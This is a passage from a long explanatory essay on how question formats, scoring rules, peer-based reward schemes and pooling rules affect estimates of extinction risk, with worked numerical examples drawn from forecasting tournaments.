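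Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed by the question's format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, guessed that the tournament's experts already had settled views and that its superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities. A commenter agreed but noted that if the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude, their median for extinction would still fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000. At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters.

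### What risk ladders can and can't fix

A risk ladder lists dangers in order of likelihood so that people can place a new risk among familiar ones. Health and safety agencies use such aids to communicate risks, and it seems natural to use them to ask about risks too. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments on whether this works.

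In three experiments, participants estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. It would have made no difference if people had a definite probability in mind, since 1 in 20,000 and 5 in 100,000 are the same number. Some participants saw a risk ladder in the first experiment, and some saw a set of comparison risks in the other two. Neither aid reduced the effect of the scale or brought people's estimates into closer agreement with their ratings of the same hazards on other scales.

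The scales differ in which answers are easy to write. A person who wants to answer 1 in 15 million writes 15,000,000 on the first scale, 0.0067 on the second, and 0.0000067% on a percentage scale. Anyone who uses only whole numbers above zero can't go below 1 in 100,000 on the second scale or 1% on a percentage scale.

The one benefit of comparison risks in these experiments was that they reduced gross overestimates of rare events, while changing estimates for more common hazards less. The examples in the extinction survey may therefore have corrected a real error, but the experiments give no reason to think that the examples also removed the influence of the "1 in X" format.

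Examples can also push an estimate up. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger's figure was around 1 in 50,000. Death records show that the example helped her, but nobody can check whether the move from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction was an improvement.

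### Splitting an event into causes

Estimates also tend to grow when the questioner splits an event into named causes. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, which depends on the evidence and examples that it brings to mind:

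judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

People judge extinction more likely when the question lists possible causes. "Human extinction by 2100" may bring little to mind, while "extinction by 2100 through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, AI or anything else" describes the same event but reminds people of ways it could happen. The estimate rises further if people judge each cause separately and someone adds up the answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn forecasters about the resulting inconsistency, such as thinking a war somewhere in the world is less likely than the regional wars that would make it up.

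Rounding makes this worse. Suppose someone puts the total risk of extinction at 1%, then fills in a questionnaire about ten causes that they consider equally likely. They should give each cause 0.1%. But if they answer in whole percentages, they will either round each cause up to 1% to avoid calling it impossible, which brings their total to 10%, or round each one down to zero, which makes their total zero.

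The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament show no sign of this inflation. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to less than half of their 1% median for all causes, which leaves room for causes not listed. But medians from separate questions don't have to add up, so some individuals may still have given inconsistent estimates.

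A questioner can instead split an event into successive steps. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend diagrams of conditional probabilities, partly because these let people avoid working with tiny numbers directly. Someone who can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 may still have a reasonable view about each of four steps that have a 10% chance. But if the guesses for the steps are poor, their product will be too. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on more dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both use the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

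### Why scoring rules barely discipline small numbers

Forecasting tournaments usually encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score if they state their true credence. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the person gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

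If the true chance is p and someone says q, her average loss from the error is

Brier: (q − p)²

log: p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The losses are tiny when p is tiny. For an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, they are:

| Stated probability | Average Brier loss | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000000008 | 0.0001 |
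| 0 | 0.00000001 | infinite |

Suppose a sponsor deducts $1,000 from a forecaster's prize for each point of penalty. Someone who overstates a 1-in-10,000 risk tenfold loses less than a tenth of a cent on average under the Brier score, and about 67 cents under the log score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock define the Brier score in a way that doubles it, but the average loss is still less than a fifth of a cent. The Brier score also gives people almost no reason to avoid rounding the risk down to zero.

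Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the log score for extinction risk because it is more sensitive at very low probabilities, and because a forecaster who calls an event impossible can never recover if it happens. But its penalties also shrink as probabilities do. Overstating a small probability p tenfold adds about 6.7 × p to the average loss, so for an event with a 1 in 10 million chance, the log score penalizes this error no more than the Brier score does at 1 in 10,000.

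These are long-run averages, and tournaments are short. If a tournament asks about 100 independent events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, there is a 99% probability that none of them happens. If none does, whoever gave the lowest numbers gets the best score under either rule, and someone who answered zero every time gets a perfect score. Karger makes much the same point in the interview, saying that if people forecast a set of one-in-a-billion events, we will probably never learn whether the person who said 1% or the person who said 1 in a million was right.

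Some scholars would penalise underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, because they consider underestimating the worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock disagree. They want forecasters to report the probabilities they actually believe and leave policymakers to weigh the stakes. This seems right for anyone using the expected-value formula, which already multiplies the probability by the stakes, so inflating the forecast because of the stakes would count them twice.

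### Why extinction bets can't pay the winner

A more basic problem with scoring rules is that nobody can pay or collect a reward after extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking an employee how likely her firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, when the firm itself will pay her for accuracy at the end of the quarter. She gets the money only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero whatever she believes. A forecaster whose prize depends on humanity's survival has the same incentive to say that extinction is impossible.

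Someone worried about extinction could borrow money now and repay it later only if humanity is still here. But when the risk is small, it barely affects the terms of the loan. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should be willing to repay up to $1,001 on a $1,000 loan, and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should be willing to repay up to $1,000.10. Ordinary uncertainty about interest rates and whether the borrower will repay would obscure that 90-cent difference.

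Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward people without waiting for the outcome. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them, all of which base a person's reward on what other people say.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and paying each forecaster more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the true answer herself.

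Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might settle on an easier answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. A lazy guess gives 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Any of these wins the prize if all three people give it. But suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that someone in the group does. If everyone also expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer, 500 million is the only answer they can all agree on.

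In the main test, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group received no reward for accuracy, a second was rewarded based on the truth, and a third was rewarded for predicting the answers of a group of superforecasters. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. This is good evidence that promising people a reward for predicting superforecasters can improve ordinary forecasts. However, Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a separate group with a better record than their own, whereas the proposed method has two similar teams predict each other. Skilled forecasters might also be better at coordinating on a convenient answer.

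*Improving Low-Probability Judgments*, a 2025 paper by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, tested a related method called proxy scoring on low-probability events. People earn more under proxy scoring if their answers are close to a combination of everyone's answers. Lehmann reports that it made estimates significantly more accurate than simply asking people did, and that the Brier score helped about as much. The Brier score's effect is a little surprising, given how small its penalties are. One possible reason is that people try harder when they know they will be scored, whatever the formula. Lehmann thinks behaviour depends on how people perceive the incentives rather than on the actual mechanism.

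Critics object that these methods reward agreement, even when the agreed answer is wrong. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks nobody on the other team knows about it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

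This helps with missing facts, but it doesn't correct habits that forecasters share. Suppose a superforecaster privately puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million, but knows that people like her usually say 1%. She earns most by saying 1%, and if the others reason the same way, the two teams can agree on a number that nobody believes. Karger and colleagues rely on the forecasters' good records to prevent this bias, but those records come from questions about elections, economies and other ordinary events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which participants gave their own beliefs about extinction and predicted what others would say. The paper mainly reports the participants' own beliefs.

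### The Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people say what they think and predict how others will answer. They earn rewards for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether the risk of extinction this century is above 1 in 1,000. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes then score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The scoring relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will therefore expect more people to share that belief than a sceptic would, and will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts.

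In most tests of the method, researchers don't explain it to participants but just tell them that truthful answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. It often works. In one experiment, people facing a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but only 47% if they had been told this, close to the 44% that a third group actually gave. In another, the claim reduced the share who said they would vote for a donation from 81% to 66%, while 40% voted for one when the money was real. These results show that people are more honest when they believe honesty earns more, but they provide little evidence about the scoring formula. One experiment left out the claim and showed people only their running scores. They became more accurate as it went on, claiming to recognise fewer names that the researchers had made up.

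The truth serum is poorly suited to extinction risk. It works with categories, so it can't directly elicit a number like 1 in 15 million. It also assumes that people start from the same prior and differ only in the evidence they have seen since, but in the dispute over AI, the two sides' priors can differ more than 600-fold.

Like reciprocal scoring, it can reward people for agreeing on a false answer. This happened in a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues with peer prediction, a simpler relative that pays people based on how their reports match. Over many rounds, participants soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. The task required no effort, which favours fixed pay, but the result shows that this kind of reward can make people less truthful than no reward at all.

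*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people make predictions one after another. After each prediction, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, the market lasts ten predictions on average. The market pays all but a few participants according to how close they were to the final prediction. The payment works like a log score, with the final prediction in place of the truth. This makes sense if the last person has learned from the earlier predictions and therefore knows more than anyone before her.

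Lehmann says self-resolving markets look very good in existing studies, but wants tests closer to real use, partly to see whether experienced traders can manipulate them. For extinction, it matters whether later traders know more than earlier ones. If all the traders share a mistaken prior, the last prediction will contain the same mistake, and the market will pay people for having made it. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend any of these methods for practical use, and observes that simply asking people what they think mostly works well.

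### Asking for an effect, or for two risks

Researchers can ask people directly how much an action changes a risk, or they can ask for the risk with and without the action and take the difference.

Karger and colleagues choose to subtract one forecast from another. In their example, forecasters estimate the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023, and then the same chance if the United States immediately doubles its funding for the World Health Organization. Without the word "immediately", forecasters might assume that the government had doubled its funding because a dangerous outbreak was already under way, and give a higher number even if they were sure that the funding would save lives. Asking about an action taken now, with everything else unchanged, avoids this.

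The first estimate can already include some chance that the action happens anyway. Suppose the risk is 1.01% without a project and 1.00% with it, and there is a 50% chance that somebody else will carry it out. The first estimate is then 1.005%, and subtracting 1.00% from it gives 0.005 percentage points, half the true effect. Karger and colleagues mention in a footnote that asking separately for the risk if nobody takes the action would fix this.

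Subtraction worked tolerably well in their second study, in which two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar and showed large differences between policies. Nobody can observe the true effects, so the teams' agreement doesn't show that they were right, but the estimated effects were large enough that ordinary rounding wouldn't hide them. The same is true of the effect in an illustration by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in which a policy cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, or by 200 basis points.

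Rounding to whole percentages usually hides an effect of one basis point. If a project cuts the risk from 1.00% to 0.99%, someone who rounds this way says 1% both times, so the project appears to do nothing. If it cuts the risk from 0.50% to 0.49%, she says 1% and then 0%, so the project appears a hundred times as effective as it is. Among 100 people whose unrounded estimates are spread evenly between whole percentages, about 99 will report no effect and one will report an effect of 100 basis points. The average effect they report is correct, but the median is zero, and studies of extinction risk usually report medians.

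More decimal places don't help if people's answers are unstable. Suppose each answer is typically 10 basis points too high or too low, at random. The difference between two such answers is then typically off by about 14 basis points. Averaging the differences from 200 people would reduce the typical error to one basis point, which is still as large as the effect itself. For an effect the size of Greaves and MacAskill's bound, a tenth of a basis point, it would take 20,000 people to reduce the error to the size of the effect.

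If the same person answers both questions in succession, the errors partly cancel, because someone who is too pessimistic about the first will probably be too pessimistic about the second. But a person who answers 1.00% and then 0.99% has almost certainly thought of the difference first and worked backwards, so subtracting her answers adds little to what she would have said if asked for the effect directly.

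Asking for the effect directly avoids the subtraction but brings back the problems with tiny numbers, including the influence of the response scale. The wording can also bias the answer. "By how much would this grant reduce the risk?" assumes that the grant would reduce it, and a form that doesn't accept negative numbers prevents respondents from saying that the grant would increase it. It would be better to ask whether the risk would rise or fall before asking by how much.

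A questionnaire could also ask what share of the risk the action would remove. Most people find 1% of a risk easier to think about than 1 in 100,000, and a sceptic and a pessimist may give similar shares even if they disagree about the baseline. But someone still has to multiply the share by a baseline risk to get the effect, and for the people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that baseline could be either 5% or 1 in 15 million.

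## How estimates that differ by orders of magnitude are combined

A funder who has collected several probability estimates of the same risk usually needs to combine them into one number for the expected-value formula. Statisticians call this pooling. The choice of method hardly matters when the estimates are close together, but when they differ by orders of magnitude, it can affect the result more than any one person's estimate.

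Most people use one of three rules. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if the number of people is even. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root if there are n people, and turns the result back into a probability:

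pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is about as big as the step from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million.

In the 2023 study of AI risk, the final medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptical group. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of the corresponding odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is the square root of 0.0003, or about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

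| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0.12% | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20%, 0.12%, 1 in a billion | 6.7% | 0.12% | 0.0067% |
| 20%, 0.12%, 1 in a trillion | 6.7% | 0.12% | 0.00067% |
| 20%, 0.12%, zero | 6.7% | 0.12% | 0 |

In the second row, the choice of rule for combining the estimates is enough to change the result by a factor of a thousand. Suppose spending $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. Each life saved would then cost about $190 using the arithmetic mean, $10,400 using the median and $187,000 using the geometric mean. Bednets save a life for $4,000, so the spending is a better buy only if the arithmetic mean is used.

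A single sceptic can pull the geometric mean as low as he likes by giving a small enough estimate, and one answer of zero makes it zero. The arithmetic mean is instead sensitive to high estimates. If one of three people says 20%, the mean can't fall below about 6.7%, however good the other two's reasons for giving lower estimates.

### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean, also called linear pooling, is exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows anything about which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates this with a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either city, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Similarly, someone who thinks the worried group and the sceptics are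 equally likely to be right about AI should put the risk at 10%.

Linear pooling also fits the expected-value formula, because expected value is linear in probability. Averaging the probabilities and multiplying by the lives at stake gives the same answer as calculating the expected lives from each person's estimate and averaging the results. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that if an event matters enough for us to care about small probabilities, we should care more about the chance that the higher estimate is well founded than about exactly how low the lower one is. Chappell's argument for averaging over models has the same form.

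A commenter on the post replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter then described a case with the same ten numbers where the tenth person is right. The question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence this year. Nine people calculate how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance, while the tenth looks up the sequence and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Any formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result in both cases.

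Mathematicians have tried to choose between rules by listing properties that a good one should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) includes an annotated bibliography of this work, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out the main theorems. One theorem is about rules under which the pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event, and the group assigns the same probabilities as its members if they all agree. With more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic means, weighted or unweighted, meet both requirements.

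Geometric pooling fails the first requirement. Suppose Anna and Bob agree that the total risk of extinction is 10.1%, but Anna puts 10% on AI and 0.1% on pandemics, while Bob puts 0.1% on AI and 10% on pandemics. Pooling their totals geometrically gives 10.1%. Pooling AI, pandemics and survival separately and then rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a total risk of 2.2%, although both of them put it at 10.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 10.1% either way.

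Geometric pooling has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling, a property Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The worried group moves from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The geometric mean of the new estimates is 15%, and updating the old geometric mean of 1.7% also gives 15%. The arithmetic mean of the new estimates is 36%, but updating the old arithmetic mean gives 53%. With arithmetic pooling, someone who controlled whether the evidence came out before or after pooling could therefore change the group's answer.

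A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the two answers differ only because the weights stayed equal. The evidence was less surprising on the worried group's view, so Bayes' theorem raises that group's weight from 50% to about 73%. With the new weights, the average of the updated estimates is also 53%. If we treat the estimates as rival models, this reweighting is an advantage, because the pool gradually gives more weight to the models that better predict the evidence.

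### Shared and separate evidence

Both kinds of averaging can be wrong if people have different evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 90%, each because of private information. Together they know more than any one of them, so the group's probability should be higher than 90%. The right method here is to multiply the odds and divide out the shared prior, so that it counts only once:

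pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ prior odds

The result depends heavily on that prior. If the worried and sceptical groups had both started at 0.05%, the figure based on humanity's long survival, and then found separate evidence, the worried group's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 500 and the sceptics' by 2.4 to produce their estimates. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by 1,200, which gives a risk of 38%, higher than either group's estimate. If both had started at 33%, the figure based on large mammals, the pooled risk would be 0.06%, lower than either estimate.

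In an even simpler case, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, but every kind of average of their two estimates is 50%.

In the dispute over AI, people have mostly read the same arguments and interpreted them differently. Dietrich and List think geometric pooling suits that situation, while multiplying would count the same evidence twice. Most real groups share some of their evidence but not all of it. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, show what geometric pooling does when the evidence is separate. One person sees a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they started with the same prior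 and pool their probabilities for how biased the coin is, the result is the same as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but uses only half the evidence.

If people start with different priors, pooling their estimates mixes those priors along with their evidence. Someone who consults a sceptic only for his evidence may not want to adopt part of his prior. In disputes about extinction, where the choice of reference class can change the starting probability more than 600-fold, much of what gets pooled may be priors.

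### How the rules do on questions with known answers

Geometric pooling has a good record in forecasting tournaments. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that a version by Satopää and colleagues significantly outperformed other methods in a large geopolitical contest. On about 850 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the average log score (lower is better) was 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean in its sample, which is consistent with the median being less sensitive to outliers.

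Tests on AI forecasters show smaller differences. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.194 and the median 0.197, a difference well within the margin of error. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined 1,121 pairs of AI models and compared each pair with a stronger model. The arithmetic mean matched or beat the stronger model for 6.2% of pairs, the geometric mean for 4.6%, and a linear pool with weights learned from separate training data for 28%.

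*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers averaging log odds, for reasons it describes as empirical rather than formal. The arithmetic mean has a formal guarantee that its Brier or log score is never worse than the individual forecasters' average score. A funder who averages her advisers' estimates can therefore expect to score no worse than if she picked one adviser at random, but another rule might do better.

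These results are weak evidence about extinction risk, because few of the questions concern tiny probabilities. The Metaculus data include only forecasts between 1% and 99%. In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), 44 superforecasters forecast 123 possible events, 23 of which happened. When people's answers lie between 10% and 90%, the pooling rules usually give results within about three percentage points of each other. Tammet and colleagues also prove that for any two estimates, arithmetic, geometric and simple multiplicative pooling give results on the same side of 50%. A test that only counts correct yes-or-no predictions therefore can't distinguish these rules, even though a funder's threshold for acting on an extinction risk may be far below 1%.

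A fairer test could use 100 unrelated questions that have already been resolved, on which three people had given probabilities of 20%, 0.12% and 1 in a billion. The arithmetic mean implies that about seven of the events happened, while the geometric mean implies that almost certainly none did. The outcome would show clearly which rule suits disagreements of that size, at least on those subjects. Such questions are hard to find, since tournaments mostly ask about events whose outcome is in real doubt.

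The version by Satopää and colleagues also multiplies the pooled log odds by a constant, usually to move the estimate further from 50%. Forecasters call this extremizing, and it can help when each person knows only part of the relevant information. Doubling the log odds turns the 1.7% from the two AI groups into 0.03%. But doubling the pooled log odds of two people is the same as multiplying their odds, which is correct only if they had separate evidence and a shared prior of 50%, and hardly anyone starts from a 50% chance of extinction. For people who started at 0.05%, 1.7% is already a large increase, so extremizing it towards zero moves it in the wrong direction.

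### Combining effects on risk

A funder needs to know how much a project would reduce extinction risk, so she has to pool estimates of that reduction as well as estimates of the risk itself. Suppose the worried group and the sceptics agree that a project would cut the risk by 1% in relative terms. The worried group then expects a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, and the sceptics expect 0.0012. Averaging these gives about 0.10 percentage points. If the funder instead pools the risks geometrically with and without the project and then subtracts, she gets about 0.019 percentage points. The choice of method changes the answer about fivefold, even though the two groups agree on the proportional reduction.

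Estimates are even harder to combine when they disagree about the sign of the effect. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so nobody can take the geometric mean of a reduction of 20 basis points and an increase of 1. Pooling the risks before subtracting avoids this problem, because risks are never negative, but it can give an absurd answer. Suppose the worried group thinks a project would cut the risk from 20% to 19.8%, and the sceptics think it would raise it from 0.12% to 0.13%. The geometric mean of the two groups' risks is about 1.55% without the project and 1.60% with it, so the pooled estimate is a rise of about 5.5 basis points, even though the sceptics expect a rise of only 1 and the worried group expects a fall.

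| Method | Effect of the project |
|---|---|
| Worried group's own estimate | reduces risk by 20 basis points |
| Sceptics' own estimate | increases risk by 1 basis point |
| Arithmetic mean of the effects | reduces risk by 9.5 basis points |
| Geometric pooling of the risks, then subtraction | increases risk by about 6 basis points |

The last method makes the project nearly six times as harmful as its harshest critics think. On a log scale, the sceptics' small change counts for more than the worried group's large one, because it is a larger proportion of the sceptics' lower estimate of the risk. The arithmetic mean of the effects avoids this problem, and it is what the expected-value formula uses. The median also works with negative numbers, but it ignores their size. If two people out of three think a project does slight good and one thinks it does enormous harm, the median effect is a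 slight good.

With an arithmetic mean, the answer also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication. In the earlier example, two people differed by a factor of three on each of five inputs, and their results were 1,944,000 and 8,000 expected lives for $1 billion. The average of the two results is 976,000 lives, or about $1,000 a life. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives 256,000 lives, or about $3,900 a life, because this mixes one person's high inputs with the other's low ones. The geometric mean gives about 125,000 lives in either order, or $8,000 a life. Compared with bednets at $4,000 a life, the project is an excellent buy by the first method, a marginal one by the second and a poor one by the third.

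A funder who maximises expected value and thinks either person might be right should average the results that follow from each estimate. In the earlier example, where the risk may be either 20% or 0.1% per century, this gives about 500 more centuries. Averaging the risks first gives only ten, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 64, so neither way of combining the probabilities first is safe when the quantity that matters isn't linear in the probability.

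### The spread in the 2022 tournament

Real groups disagree even more than these examples suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near-certainty, but two gave estimates that were orders of magnitude lower. The 15 general experts on existential risk differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

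The AI experts' answers about extinction by 2030 were far more scattered, spanning about ten orders of magnitude. This probably exaggerates how much they disagreed. People who all think an event won't happen in the next few years might write anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion without disagreeing about what to do. Such differences hardly affect the arithmetic mean, but they shift the geometric mean as much as the difference between 0.001% and near-certainty does.

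Even in a group this large, a few very high or very low estimates can determine the combined estimate. If one superforecaster said 20% and the other 87 said zero, the arithmetic mean would be 0.23%, not far below the group's actual median of 0.38%. If all 88 said 0.38% and ten of them changed their answer to 1 in a trillion, the geometric mean would fall by a factor of 12.

A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero. An analyst can replace zeros with a tiny number, but the choice of number affects the result. If ten of the 88 had answered zero, replacing their answers with 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in a million would lower the result about tenfold. The median avoids these problems, which is one reason surveys of extinction risk usually report it. But the median stays the same whether the people above it answer 1% or 90%, and that difference matters to a funder who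 cares about expected value.

### Weights, copies and who gets asked

Weighting all estimates equally is often a poor choice. On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the log score by about 0.04 under every aggregation rule, which was more than the difference between the best rule and the worst.

For extinction, nobody can learn the weights from past results. A funder might give the sceptical group more weight for its forecasting record, or the worried group more for its knowledge of AI. The effect of the weights depends on how the estimates are averaged. If the sceptics get 90% of the weight, the geometric mean is 0.20%, close to their own figure, but the arithmetic mean is 2.1%, almost 18 times their figure, because the worried group's 20% estimate contributes 2 percentage points even at a tenth of the weight. To get an arithmetic mean below 1%, the funder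 would have to give the worried group less than 5% of the weight.

A linear pool can give incoherent probabilities if people get more weight on their own subject. Suppose a biologist puts extinction by pandemic at 4% and by AI at 1%, a computer scientist says the reverse, and both put survival at 95%. If a funder trusts each of them completely on their own subject, she gets 4% for pandemics, 4% for AI and 95% for survival, which adds up to 103%. She can rescale the numbers to add up to 100%, but then the pooled probability of one event depends on what people said about the others. Dietrich and List point out that a linear pool is certain to give coherent probabilities only if each person's weight is the same for every event.

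When people copy an estimate, it gets extra weight in the combined figure, which is easy to miss. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, warns that they are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers or talked to each other. Suppose four people repeat the worried group's 20% without adding any evidence, so that the funder has five estimates of 20% and one of 0.12%. The arithmetic mean rises from 10% to 17%, the median from 10% to 20%, and the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, from 1.7% to 9.3%.

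Aird's database also shows how little the choice of combining rule matters when estimates are fairly close. It converts eight estimates of total risk to a common period of a century, and they range from 1.25% to 51%. Their arithmetic mean is 18%, their median 17.6% and their geometric mean 11%. Applying the database's subjective quality weights, which give a conference survey ten times the weight of a single author, changes the arithmetic mean by less than one percentage point. However, most of these estimates come from people who chose to write about such risks, and some concern the collapse of civilisation or other events short of extinction.

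The choice of whom to ask can have a much larger effect. At a summit for people who work on existential risk, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 from any cause was 25%. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 1%. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, so a survey of specialists partly reflects who chooses to enter the field. But excluding specialists would remove the people who have studied the arguments most closely. If a panel has three members who say 20% for every one who says 0.12%, the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 6.2%. If the proportions are reversed, it gives 0.45%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities falls only from 15% to 5%.

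### Whether people should adopt the pooled number

A funder can pool other people's estimates without anyone changing their mind, but philosophers also ask whether the people who disagree should change theirs. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) begins with an example by David Christensen. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates a share of $43 while the other gets $45. They are epistemic peers because they saw the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic. Christensen thinks each should become less confident and consider both answers equally likely. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by pointing to their own calculation, because that calculation is what they disagree about.

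Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, on which you should think a peer who disagrees with you is as likely to be right as you are. Thomas Kelly once argued that you should stand firm if you judged the evidence correctly, because your peer's opinion and your own cancel out as further evidence, and the original evidence still supports your answer. He later adopted a middle position, on which your response should depend on how strongly all the evidence suggests that you made a mistake. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. It is sensible to keep your belief and conclude that something is wrong with the colleague.

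Taking the arithmetic mean gives both groups equal weight but requires a much larger proportional change from the sceptics. They would have to raise their estimate 84-fold, from 0.12% to 10%, while the worried group would only halve its own. With the geometric mean of the odds, both groups change their odds by a factor of 14. Elga's view supports the arithmetic mean if each group is equally likely to have the right model. If both groups have interpreted the same evidence imperfectly, the geometric mean is at least as natural a compromise.

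The two groups may not be peers, since their members are good at different things. With estimates of 20% and 0.12%, a side that treated the other's number as proof of bad judgement, as Lackey does with her colleague, would be assuming that its own is right. Dismissing an estimate like 1 in a trillion this way is more reasonable, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning, which Ord and colleagues stress, is far higher than that, whatever one thinks about AI.

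If everyone adopts the pooled number, later researchers may mistake the group's perfect agreement for strong evidence. It is safer for people to record the estimates they held before hearing from anyone else, even if they then act on the pooled number.

### What a single number leaves out

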